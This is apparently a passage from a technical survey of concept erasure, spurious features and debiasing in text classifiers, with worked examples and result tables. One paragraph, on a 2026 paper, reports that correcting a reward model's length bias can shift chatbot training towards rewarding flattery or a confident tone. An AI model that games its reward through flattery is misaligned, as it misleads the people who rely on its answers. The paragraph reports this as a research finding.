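Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe for an unwanted feature may also use information needed for the main task, because that information can help it separate the groups by a wider margin. This may happen even when the numbers that encode the unwanted feature are enough to predict it perfectly.

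In the example above, suppose the first number records overlap and the second records something else that the task needs. A clean probe would have weights (1, 0) and turn (3, 4) into (0, 4), leaving the second number unchanged. The probe with weights (2, 1) changes the second number from 4 to 2. For a text without overlap, (0, 4), it changes the second number to 3.2. A classifier that uses only the second number ignored overlap before the erasure but responds to it afterward.

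Kumar and colleagues tested erasure on MNLI with classifiers trained not to use negation words. Erasing negation should not have affected these classifiers, but it reduced them to random guessing in every dataset where negation was correlated with the label. Stopping erasure early can make a classifier rely more on the unwanted feature than it did originally, as happened in a synthetic task. In their tests, adversarial removal, which trains the main classifier to defeat a probe, also left much of the unwanted feature in place.

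This criticism applies only partly to Joshi and colleagues, because they balanced their data. When Kumar and colleagues used MNLI data in which negation and the label were uncorrelated, accuracy stayed above chance.

Another check is to remove an equal number of random directions and compare the damage. Joshi and colleagues did not report this check for overlap, but *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reports it for grammatical information in BERT. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly. The table shows its accuracy after each kind of removal, including LEACE, a more precise method.

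| Information removed | Directions removed by INLP | After INLP | After as many random directions | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% |
| Detailed word classes | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% |
| Broad word classes | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% |

In the first two rows, removing random directions caused an even larger drop than INLP, so we can't tell from the drop whether BERT used the grammatical information. The last row is the closest to the overlap experiment. BERT's representation has 768 numbers, so 240 directions are about 31% of it, and removing that many at random caused a drop of only 4 points. If RoBERTa is similar, the number of directions removed probably doesn't explain a sharp drop after 300 rounds. The comparison is loose, however, because predicting words is a different task from NLI.

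### More precise erasers

A simpler method is to equalise averages, because a linear probe can't detect a feature if texts with and without it have the same average representation. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) shows that removing the single direction between the two averages hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as many rounds of INLP, and disturbs other information less. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for equalising the averages while changing the representations as little as possible. For a feature that is either present or absent, LEACE removes at most one direction.

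Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE to erase the nine cues that BERT relied on in MNLI, most of them forms of overlap and negation. Erasing nine cues removes at most nine directions, yet accuracy on MNLI fell by about 15 points. RoBERTa seems to have been affected less, since its accuracy on SNLI fell by only 2 points.

The effect was different in a toxicity task, where most of the cues were mentions of groups such as religions or ethnicities. There, LEACE raised BERT's lowest accuracy across combinations of group and label from 59.0% to 65.4%. Joshi and colleagues would predict this pattern, although Ravuru and Srivastava describe overlap as logically independent of the NLI label.

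But the MNLI cues also correlated with the label, and that alone can make erasure harmful. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if a feature correlates with a two-valued label, equalising the averages must either destroy the linear signal for the label or leave the feature detectable among examples with the same label.

Suppose a representation contains a score that is 1 for entailed pairs and 0 for others. If 90% of high-overlap pairs and 10% of the rest are entailed, the two groups' average scores are 0.9 and 0.1. The eraser can equalise these averages by subtracting 0.8 from the score of every high-overlap pair.

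| Pair | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed, high overlap | 1 | 0.2 |
| Entailed, other | 1 | 1 |
| Not entailed, high overlap | 0 | −0.8 |
| Not entailed, other | 0 | 0 |

An entailed pair with high overlap now scores only 0.2 more than a non-entailed pair without it, so a little noise will make them hard to tell apart. Among entailed pairs, overlap can still be inferred from the score. The same calculation would apply to "!!" if it were this strongly correlated with the label, so the 15-point loss can't be attributed to necessity alone. Joshi and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing.

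Better erasure methods can reduce the losses caused by correlation. He and colleagues equalise the averages separately for each label, which recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost on chest X-rays. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) changes representations only in directions in which the representations of real texts vary, and was tested on 13 language models.

More precise erasure has limited benefits, though. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved that erasers that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions once the final linear step is retrained without a penalty on large weights. These erasers differ only in how they adjust the rest of the representation, and retraining undoes those adjustments.

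Two other studies help answer the objection that "!!" was artificial. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) erased information about which language a document was written in from representations used to match summaries of Swiss court cases across languages. Language is a natural feature, but it is irrelevant to which case a summary describes. Erasing it improved matching in every test except one where matching was already perfect.

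*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite result for negation. Using LEACE to erase negation from the middle of BERT lowered accuracy on a negation task from 59% to 45.7%. Random erasure of the same strength hardly changed the distances between sentences that differ only in negation, which suggests that the damage was specific to negation. The contrast between irrelevant and necessary features therefore has decent support even without the "!!" experiment.

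Most of these erasure results come from small models. A cruder test for larger models deletes words from the input. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removes all nouns from MNLI and measures how much of their above-chance accuracy models keep. GPT-4o kept 56%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%, compared with 72% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Nouns often determine whether one sentence entails another, so a model that uses them properly should lose a lot of accuracy without them. RoBERTa had trained on MNLI and could presumably use the dataset's artifacts instead. On the much smaller RTE dataset, RoBERTa kept only 19%, while GPT-4o kept 48%.

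### Why debiased models still encode overlap

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that when a debiasing method makes a model rely less on overlap, the model's representation contains more information about overlap.

They tested several methods that use a weak second model to capture the bias. One of these, debiased focal loss, multiplies each example's usual loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label. With γ = 2, an example's weight is 0.01 when p is 0.9 and 0.81 when p is 0.1. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that contradict the bias.

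The study used compression to measure how easily a probe can detect overlap. Suppose a sender transmits a list that shows, for each of 18,542 sentence pairs, whether every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. Half the pairs have this property, so a plain list takes 18,542 bits. A recipient who has the model's representations and a probe that learns as the list arrives needs fewer bits. A compression of 3.2 means about 5,800 bits, and a compression of 4.9 means about 3,800.

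Debiasing made overlap easier to detect in BERT. Compression was 1.9 before fine-tuning, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI, and between 3.6 and 4.9 with debiasing. The debiased models also got 53% to 75% of the non-entailed HANS pairs designed to test overlap right, compared with 39% without debiasing. Increasing γ, which strengthens the debiasing, made overlap still easier to detect.

Joshi and colleagues explain that a model needs a necessary feature so it can combine it with others. For example, a probe can detect "not" in a representation of "not good". The model has no such use for an irrelevant feature, so that feature should fade from the representation once it stops predicting the label. They measured compression in RoBERTa-large after ordinary training and after four debiasing methods.

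| Training | Overlap | Negation | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling (discarding examples to balance the data) | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Group-DRO (focusing on the group with the highest loss) | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |
| Product of experts (combining predictions with a weak model's) | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |

As predicted, overlap and negation stayed at least as easy to detect with every method. The compression of "!!" was also predicted to fall, but it fell clearly only with subsampling and Group-DRO and hardly changed with the other two methods. Even at a compression of 10.2, "!!" was much easier to detect than overlap, probably because it is a fixed string in a fixed place.

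To control the correlation exactly, they also trained small neural networks on sequences of ten whole numbers. In one task, the label is 1 if the first two numbers match, and whether the sequence contains a 2 is irrelevant. In the other, a 2 reverses the label, much as "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

| First two numbers match | Sequence contains a 2 | Label when the 2 is irrelevant | Label when the 2 is necessary |
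|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1 |

As the correlation between the 2 and the label weakened, the 2 became harder to detect when it was irrelevant, but remained easy to detect when it was necessary. This held even with no correlation, since the network had to identify the necessary 2 to work out the answer.

This explains why a necessary feature stays detectable, but doesn't fully explain why debiasing would make it more detectable. Perhaps a model that can no longer rely on overlap has to identify high-overlap pairs to process them more closely.

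The table also shows that a representation doesn't have to encode every feature that the label depends on. If all four rows are equally common, half the sequences with a 2 have the label 1, and so do half of those without. A layer that stored only the final answer would therefore contain no information about the 2, and trying to erase the 2 there would not reduce accuracy. Erasing it from an earlier layer, before the network had combined it with the first two numbers, would reduce accuracy to chance. The effect of erasing a necessary feature thus depends on which layer it is erased from. The drop that Joshi and colleagues observed suggests that RoBERTa's final representation still mixes overlap with the information it needs for the answer.

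## How removing an irrelevant feature can lower accuracy

Removing a necessary feature such as word overlap lowers accuracy because the label depends on it. A feature is irrelevant if changing it doesn't change the label. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, showed that removing an irrelevant feature can also lower accuracy, even when it adds no information to the rest of the input. The loss comes from how a model handles cases its training data doesn't cover, and it affects some groups of examples far more than others.

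### Two explanations that do not apply

Researchers already had two explanations for such losses. One is that the core features, which determine the label, are noisy or incomplete. A summary by the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a blurred photo, where the background helps identify the object. Similarly, a director's name might be a useful hint if a review is too short to reveal much else.

The other explanation is that removal damages the core features. Trying to remove information about gender from a photo of a weightlifter may also blot out the weights and the bar. Imprecisely erasing a feature from a text classifier can do similar damage.

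Khani and Liang's setup rules out both lost information and damage to the core features as causes of the drop in accuracy. The input contains a list z of core features and a spurious feature s. The target y is exactly a weighted sum of the core features, with fixed true weights, and s is a weighted sum of the same features with different weights. Since z determines both y and s, s adds no information about y beyond what z provides. Deleting s also leaves z intact because s is a separate entry in the input.

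### One training example

The smallest example has two core features, z₁ and z₂, with true weights [2, 2], so y = 2z₁ + 2z₂. The spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂ for some number α. The only training point has z = [1, 0], s = 1 and y = 2, so it contains no information about the second feature.

Many sets of weights fit one example perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to do in problems like this one. Without s, the weights are [2, 0], whose squares sum to 4. With s, the model can give z₁ and s a weight of 1 each. These weights also yield 2 on the training example, but their squares sum to 2.

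The model with s therefore predicts z₁ + s. Since s = z₁ + αz₂, this equals 2z₁ + αz₂, so the model gives the unseen second feature a weight of α. The true weight is 2, and the model without s uses 0. Removing s thus raises the error when α is between 0 and 4, because α is then closer to 2 than 0 is. The table shows the predictions for a new example with z = [1, 1], where the right answer is 4.

| α | Value of s | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
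|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Something similar could happen with film reviews. Suppose a model has learned a positive weight for "Spielberg", but none of the labelled reviews contains "exhilarating". If new reviews with "exhilarating" often mention Spielberg, his name will raise their scores and improve the predictions, even though it isn't praise. If his name instead tends to appear with "overlong", another word missing from the labelled reviews, the same weight will make the predictions worse.

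### The general condition

Khani and Liang's Proposition 1 states exactly when removal hurts. The model's weight w on s depends on how well s and y agree in the part of the feature space that the training examples cover. Removing s raises the error on a group of test examples if s and y agree in the same direction in the uncovered part as in the covered part, and w is less than twice the best weight for that group.

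Using s changes the average squared error by w²B − 2wA, where A measures the agreement between s and y in the uncovered part and B measures how much s varies there. If w is positive, using s lowers the error when w is less than 2A/B. In the two-feature example, w = 1. If z₂² averages 1 in the test group, then A = 2α and B = α², which again gives the range 0 < α < 4.

A and B depend on the test group, so the same removal can help one group and harm another. Suppose there are three core features with true weights [2, 2, 2], s has weights [1, 2, −2], and the only training example involves the first feature. The model with s behaves as if its weights were [2, 2, −2], while the model without s has [2, 0, 0]. Removal therefore harms a group whose examples differ mainly in the second feature and helps one whose examples differ mainly in the third. (The paper's prose has these two outcomes the other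 way round, but its own weights imply this order.)

Khani and Liang proved that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when it has no core features in common with the target, or when the dataset is balanced, meaning that s and y are independent. They illustrate the second case with true weights [1, 0, 1, 0] for y and [1, 1, −1, −1] for s. The training examples are [1, 0, 0, 0] with y = 1 and [0, 1, 0, 0] with y = 0. In both, s = 1, so s carries no information about y, yet its weight in the model is still 1/3. The first two rows below are their test examples, and the last two are another pair with the same values of s and y.

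| Test example | s | True y | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2, 1, 0] | 1 | 1 | −1/3 | 0 |
| [0, 2, 0, 1] | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| [0, 0, 1, −2] | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| [−1, 1, 1, −2] | 1 | 0 | −2/3 | −1 |

Removing s helps on the first pair and hurts on the second, although s and y are equally balanced in both. The numbers in this example depend on coding the target as 1 and 0, since with 1 and −1 the weight on s would be zero. The general proof doesn't depend on the coding, but it lets the prover choose the core features freely. It therefore shows that removing s can lower accuracy even when s and y are balanced, but not that it usually does.

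### Average, group and worst-case accuracy

Khani and Liang tested whether the effect occurs outside linear theory by training classifiers with and without a suspect feature on three datasets, repeating each experiment 50 times.

- **Paired digits.** Each image shows two handwritten digits side by side, and the task is to read the left one. The suspect feature is the label of the right digit, which matches the left one in 90% of cases. Both digits stay in the image when the feature is removed.
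- **Celebrity photos.** The task is to tell whether the person is wearing lipstick. The suspect feature is a separate input that records whether the person is wearing earrings.
- **Toxic comments.** The task is to tell whether a Wikipedia comment is toxic. The suspect features are 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese".

For the comments, they used logistic regression, the simple weighted classifier described at the start. Its inputs were tf-idf features, which are word counts weighted towards words found in few comments. They trained it on 500 labelled comments that each contained at least one of the terms. They removed the terms by replacing them all with the same placeholder.

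Average accuracy is the share of test examples that a model classifies correctly. Worst-case accuracy counts an example as correct only if the prediction stays right for every possible value of the suspect feature, for example, when any other identity term replaces the original. A model that never receives the feature scores the same on both measures.

| Dataset | Average accuracy with the feature | Worst-case accuracy with the feature | Both accuracies without it |
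|---|---|---|---|
| Paired digits | 92.7% | 47.3% | 92.1% |
| Celebrity photos | 83.5% | 66.7% | 82.5% |
| Toxic comments | 90.1% | 74.9% | 89.0% |

Removing the feature lowered average accuracy by about a point or less but raised worst-case accuracy by 14 to 45 points. Khani and Liang proved that, in the linear setting, removal always lowers worst-case error if the model was using the feature. For any example, some value of the feature s makes the models with and without it agree (s = z₁ in the two-feature example), so the worst value of s can only increase the error of the model that uses it.

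A third measure is accuracy within each group. In the celebrity photo results, average accuracy changed only slightly, even though accuracy within groups changed substantially in opposite directions.

| Group | Share of photos | Accuracy with the earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
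| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |

Accuracy fell in the two groups that fit the usual pattern and rose in the two that don't. Because the groups that lost accuracy are larger, average accuracy fell by a point. A developer who cares most about the lowest group accuracy would still strongly prefer the second model.

Khani and Liang compared accuracy on toxic and non-toxic comments across the 17 terms. The largest gap between two terms fell from 70.1 to 28.4 points among toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 points among non-toxic ones. But the gaps narrowed partly because the new model caught fewer toxic comments. Accuracy on non-toxic comments containing "gay" rose by 19 points, while accuracy on toxic comments containing it fell by 40. The original model presumably treated the word as a sign of abuse, so it flagged harmless comments but also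 caught abusive ones.

Removing the feature makes the model more robust in the sense that swapping one identity term for another no longer changes the prediction. However, it may not improve predictions for every group of comments, or maintain accuracy on a new mix of comments.

The toxicity result is also weaker evidence for the new explanation than the digit result. Khani and Liang found comments that were toxic about some groups but not others, and labels that looked biased, such as a toxic label for "username is gay". In such cases, the identity term helps predict the label in a way the rest of the comment cannot, so some of the loss in accuracy fits the older explanation that the core features are incomplete. This does not settle whether a classifier should use identity terms.

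### More data, labelled or not

If the loss comes from gaps in the training data, more data should reduce it. In the linear setting, once the training examples cover every core feature, the models with and without s both recover the true weights, so s makes no difference. Khani and Liang confirmed this on the paired digits, where the difference between the two models shrank with more labelled images.

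More data may not remove the incentive to use such features, however. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied linear regression with noisy targets and a penalty on large weights, which developers often add to reduce errors on new data. They measured reliance by replacing the core features with unrelated ones and checking whether the output still correlated with the original target. With enough data and no penalty, the expected reliance was zero. But they proved that the penalty that gives the lowest error on data like the training data lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance. The reason is similar to that in the two-feature example, since a penalty on large weights favors spreading weight across correlated features. They varied the penalty and did not remove the feature, so their result concerns the same trade-off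 but does not test removal.

Unlabelled data can also help a model do without the suspect feature. In Khani and Liang's method, robust self-training, a first model trains on the labelled examples with the feature included. This model then labels a larger set of unlabelled examples, and a second model learns from both sets without the feature. In the two-feature example, an unlabelled input z = [0, 1] has s = α, so the first model labels it α. The second model learns to give z₂ a weight of α, so it can predict this label without s.

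In the linear setting, with enough unlabelled examples, the second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first on ordinary data, so it also repeats the first model's errors about unseen features. In the experiments, it did better than this theory suggests. Average accuracy returned to 92.7% on the digits and rose to 83.2% on the photos. Accuracy on photos with earrings only was 58.7%, close to the 59.1% of the model trained without the feature and far above the original 33.3%.

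On the toxic comments, self-training reached 89.6% accuracy, recovering about half of the 1.1 points lost. Khani and Liang attribute some of the remaining loss to comments and labels for which the identity term matters, and unlabelled text cannot recover that part. The results on the digits and photos suggest that a feature can be useful during training even if the finished model should ignore it.

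### When reliance shifts to another feature

Most datasets contain more than one spurious feature, and removing one can increase a model's reliance on the others. Khani and Liang describe a case with three core features, whose true weights are [2, 2, 2], and a single training example, z = [1, 0, 0] with y = 2. The two spurious features are s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃, and both equal 1 in the training example.

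| Spurious features available | Weight on s₁ | Implicit weights on the core features |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ and s₂ | 2/3 | [2, −2, −2] |
| s₁ only | 1 | [2, −3, 0] |
| Neither | none | [2, 0, 0] |

With both spurious features available, z₁, s₁ and s₂ each get a weight of 2/3. Without s₂, the other two make up the difference, and the weight on s₁ rises to 1. This makes the model more sensitive to changes in s₁ and moves its implicit weight on the second core feature further from the true value of 2. Removing both spurious features would have reduced that error.

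The celebrity photos gave a similar result when the model could use both hair colour and earrings. The second feature is labelled as a necklace in one of the paper's tables, but the numbers there match those reported elsewhere for the earrings model. Removing hair colour lowered average accuracy from 83.9% to 83.5%, and worst-case accuracy under changes to the earrings feature from 68.5% to 66.7%. Accuracy was already lowest for people wearing earrings but no lipstick, and it fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. These changes are small but in the predicted direction.

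*A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (2023) found the same general pattern in image classifiers and named it after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that a group can lose accuracy even if no remaining cue gains weight. Suppose the core feature contributes 2 towards the right label, cue A contributes 3 towards whichever label it suggests, and cue B contributes 1.5. The prediction is right if the total is above zero.

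| Cues removed | A misleading, B helpful | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.5 (right) | 2 − 3 − 1.5 = −2.5 (wrong) |
| B | 2 − 3 = −1 (wrong) | 2 − 3 = −1 (wrong) |
| A | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 (right) | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 (right) |

Removing B harms the group in which B offset A's misleading influence. Removing A, the stronger cue, is enough to make every prediction correct. Alavi proved that in this kind of linear model, removing more cues never lowers the accuracy of the worst group, although it can lower the accuracy of other groups. Neural networks trained on images behaved much as the theory predicted. The theory assumes that removing a cue changes nothing else, and Alavi shows that edits that accidentally alter the core feature can undo the benefit.

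*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a similar risk for the reward models used to train chatbots. If developers correct a reward model's preference for long answers, training may favour flattery or a confident tone instead. The paper also cites experiments in which reducing the influence of length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Length carries some real information about quality in those cases, so the loss can be explained without Khani and Liang's account.

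### Evidence from pretrained models

Khani and Liang trained logistic regression and small neural networks on few labelled examples. Pretraining might weaken the effect, because a pretrained model already has some information about words missing from the labelled data. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), it is unclear how to mitigate shortcuts when fine-tuning a pretrained model.

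Removing identity terms can lower BERT's accuracy. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) deleted 25 such words from about 24,000 training posts and from the test posts, all taken from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. BERT's F1 score fell from 67.9 to 63.4, mainly because it missed more hate speech. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 89.8% on newspaper articles that contained the same words and were nearly all harmless. The F1 score fell by less than a point on posts from another forum.

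These words may have been relevant, though. Kennedy and colleagues argue that they indicate hate speech only in certain contexts, which makes them more like "not" than "Spielberg". They got a better result by keeping the words and penalising the model for relying on them apart from their context. With a mild penalty, the F1 score was 69.5 and accuracy on the newspaper articles was 83.2%.

Swapping identity terms instead of deleting them can make individual predictions less sensitive to the terms but error rates less equal between some groups. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, added copies of training comments with the terms swapped. BERT's predictions became less sensitive to the terms, but accuracy fell by 1.1 to 1.6 points. The gap in the rate of missed toxicity between comments about Black and white people grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points,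 while the gaps for gender and religion shrank.

Ravuru and Srivastava saw a similar trade-off when they retrained only BERT's final layer on toxicity data balanced for the cues they had found. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. They also used another method, product of experts, to compare suppressing these cues, most of them related to identity, with suppressing a list of insults. For all eight groups they tested, suppressing the identity-related cues gave higher accuracy on non-toxic comments about the group and lower accuracy on toxic ones than suppressing the insults did.

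None of these studies isolates Khani and Liang's mechanism. A direct test would be to fine-tune the same large model with and without a feature known to be irrelevant, using training sets of several sizes. If gaps in the data cause the drop in accuracy, the drop should shrink as the training set grows.

Larger models can sometimes be made less sensitive to a feature without losing accuracy, but the methods that do this avoid retraining. When Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues told Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, to judge comments fairly, its answers depended less on identity terms and its accuracy stayed level or rose. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026), suppressing influential words that a model had judged unimportant improved its answers to maths problems. In both cases the model had already learned from data that included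 the words, so it did not have to make up for information that might have been lost by removing them before training.

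## Estimating how much a feature affects the label

Removing identity terms from a toxicity classifier can lower its accuracy, and it is hard to tell whether that is a real loss without knowing how much the true label depends on those terms. Several researchers have tried to estimate this dependence from data. Their methods test for two different things: whether the true label depends on a feature, and whether a trained model does.

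A model can treat a word as evidence for a label even when the true label doesn't depend on that word. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, filtered Amazon reviews until every review containing "movie" was negative, then fine-tuned RoBERTa on them. Before fine-tuning, the words closest to "movie" in the model's representation included "film" and "music". Afterwards, the model treated "movie" much like a criticism, and the closest words included "flawed" and "disappointing". A score measuring how far the sentiment of the neighbouring words moved was 67.4 for "movie", compared with 0.09 after training on a random sample of reviews.

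Conversely, the sentiment of a film review depends on its favourable words, yet BERT's predictions hardly changed when Ravuru and Srivastava edited out individual ones.

### Comparing sentences that differ in one word

Wang and Culotta call a word genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to be a determining factor in the label. To estimate this, they look for pairs of sentences that are nearly the same apart from the word. They start with the 270 to 366 words in each dataset that have the largest weights in a simple classifier. For each sentence containing such a word, they take up to five words on either side, represent them with BERT, and find the most similar context that lacks the word. With labels coded as 1 and −1, the word's estimated effect over N sentences is

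τ = (1/N) Σ (label of the sentence − label of its match).

For example, "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" matches "it works under the direction of kevin". Both sentences are positive, so the pair adds 0. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence and matches "it's rare to see a movie that", which comes from a negative one, so the pair adds 2. But "rare" isn't a negative word. The second sentence is presumably negative because of the words after the matched passage, which the method ignores.

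These estimates did not separate genuine words from spurious ones well by themselves. Wang and Culotta plot eight words, including "masterpiece" and "spielberg", whose estimated effects are very similar. The quality of the matches was more informative, since genuine words tended to have closer matches. Perhaps this is because a word like "boring" fits into stock sentences that reviewers also use with other adjectives.

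They therefore trained a second small classifier to label words as genuine or spurious. Two annotators labelled 113 to 264 words per dataset and agreed on about 96% of them. The word classifier's inputs included the estimated effect, several measures of match quality and the word's weight in the original classifier. The table shows the word classifier's AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a random genuine word above a random spurious one. Guessing would give 0.5.

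| Word classifier trained on | Film reviews | Kindle book reviews | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the same dataset | 0.776 | 0.657 | 0.823 | 0.686 |
| Words from the other dataset for the same task | 0.741 | 0.699 | 0.726 | 0.744 |

When the training words came from another dataset, the scores fell in two cases and rose in two, so a developer may not need to label words again for each new collection. However, even at its best score, the classifier ranks nearly one pair in five in the wrong order. It also wrongly labeled "parasites" as spurious in toxic comments. Wang and Culotta attribute many errors to genuine words that were too rare to have good matches.

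They then removed words from the classifier, starting with those most likely to be spurious. On sentences where a spurious word pointed to the wrong label, such as negative sentences with "spielberg", AUC improved by up to 20% for film reviews and 30% for book reviews. On the more common sentences where the word pointed to the right label, AUC fell by about 20%, so overall performance gradually declined. On examples that lacked the usual correlation, accuracy improved by up to 20% for toxic comments and 30% for tweets.

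A stricter version looks only for matches with the opposite label. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020), a word counts as causal if its best match has a similarity above 0.95, as with "Fantastic film" and "Terrible film". Words that pass this test are very likely to be causal, but many causal words fail it because they have no close enough match.

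Wang and Culotta used the words that passed to create new training examples. In their book review data, "free" was associated with negative labels because of sentences like "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". Replacing "boring" with "interesting" and reversing the label gives "free" a positive example too. Training on these examples raised accuracy by 12 to 25 points on reviews that people had rewritten. Examples made from one person's list of about 50 causal words worked about as well as 1,700 human-rewritten reviews.

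### When a word goes with its context

Matching works poorly for a word that nearly always appears in the same kind of text. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, address this problem. They estimate the average treatment effect, the average change in the label when someone switches a feature T from absent to present and leaves the rest of the text, X, as it was:

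ATE = E[Y | X, do(T = 1)] − E[Y | X, do(T = 0)], averaged over all X.

Take 200 invented reviews in which a high rating usually goes with favourable wording.

| Wording | Rating in the text | Reviews | Share labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | "8/10" | 90 | 100% |
| Favourable | none | 10 | 80% |
| Unfavourable | "8/10" | 10 | 20% |
| Unfavourable | none | 90 | 0% |

For either kind of wording, the rating raises the chance that a review is positive by 20 percentage points. But across all reviews, 92% of those with the rating are positive, compared with 8% of those without it, a difference of 84 points.

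The simplest method, the direct estimate, is to train a model on the reviews and compare its predictions when the rating is switched on and when it is switched off. Since wording and rating agree in 90% of cases, a model can fit the data fairly well using the rating alone. If it does, the estimated effect would be 84 points instead of 20.

A standard remedy is to weight each review using its propensity, which is the probability that a text has the feature, given the rest of the text. A review with the rating gets a weight of 1 divided by its propensity, and a review without the rating gets a weight of 1 divided by (1 minus its propensity). Here the common reviews get a weight of 1/0.9 = 1.11 and the rare ones 1/0.1 = 10. After weighting, 60% of reviews with the rating are positive, compared with 40% of those without it, which gives the correct difference of 20 points.

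Large weights make the estimate unstable. With a weight of 10, changing one label in a rare group moves the estimate by 5 points. If wording and rating disagreed in only 1% of the reviews, each rare group would contain one review with a weight of 100, and changing its label would move the estimate by 50 points. Developers also have to estimate the propensities, and mistaking a probability of 1% for 2% halves the weight.

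Bansal and Sharma combine the two methods. They start from the direct estimate and add a weighted average of the model's errors, where texts without the feature get negative weights. In the example, this average is −64 points, which lowers the estimate from 84 to 20.

Their main change is to learn the weights without first estimating a propensity. A result called the Riesz representation theorem guarantees a weight function α such that, for any suitable model f,

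E[f(X, 1) − f(X, 0)] = E[α(X, T) · f(X, T)].

The left side is the average effect of switching the feature in the model, and the right side uses only texts as they are. A neural network can learn α by minimising the average of

α(X, T)² − 2[α(X, 1) − α(X, 0)].

For the 200 reviews, this gives the same weights as before, 1.11 and 10, with a minus sign for reviews without the rating. But no step divides by an estimated probability, and the squared term discourages extreme weights.

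To test the estimators on a word whose true effect they knew, Bansal and Sharma put "Treated" or "Untreated" in front of online comments and redrew the toxicity labels so that "Treated" raised the chance of a toxic label by a chosen amount. They also made the word agree with a property of the comment in 99%, 95% or 90% of cases, which they call 1%, 5% and 10% overlap. The table gives the errors in percentage points for a true effect of 50 points. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT.

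| Estimator | DistilBERT, 1% | DistilBERT, 5% | DistilBERT, 10% | BERT, 1% | BERT, 5% | BERT, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 17.0 | 11.1 | 7.5 | 20.4 | 17.4 | 11.6 |
| Propensity | 61.9 | 36.1 | 17.1 | 47.3 | 31.4 | 13.2 |
| Riesz | 15.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

The Riesz estimator is clearly the best here, except that it fails with DistilBERT at 1% overlap, including when the true effect is 30. When the true effect is 10, the direct estimate is sometimes slightly better.

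These errors probably make a single estimate look more reliable than it is. They look like errors of the average estimate over three runs, where estimates that are too high and too low cancel out. Bansal and Sharma describe them as mean absolute errors over the three runs, but for BERT at 1% overlap, the Riesz error is 1.4 with a spread of 3.4, and three absolute values that average 1.4 cannot have a spread that large.

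### Training towards the estimated effect

Most methods for removing spurious correlations try to make a feature's effect on the prediction zero. Bansal and Sharma argue that this effect should equal the feature's effect on the label. One of their examples is an ambiguously worded review that contains "8/10". The rating is useful evidence there, but it could mislead a classifier if the rest of the review were clearly negative.

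The training method adds a copy of each text with the feature switched and chooses the copy's label to match the estimated effect. Suppose 10% of reviews without a high rating are positive, and the estimated effect of a high rating is 50 percentage points. In the copies with a high rating added, the method keeps the positive labels and changes a random 56% (0.5/0.9) of the negative labels to positive, which raises the share of positive labels from 10% to 60%. If the developer sets the effect to zero, every copy keeps its original label.

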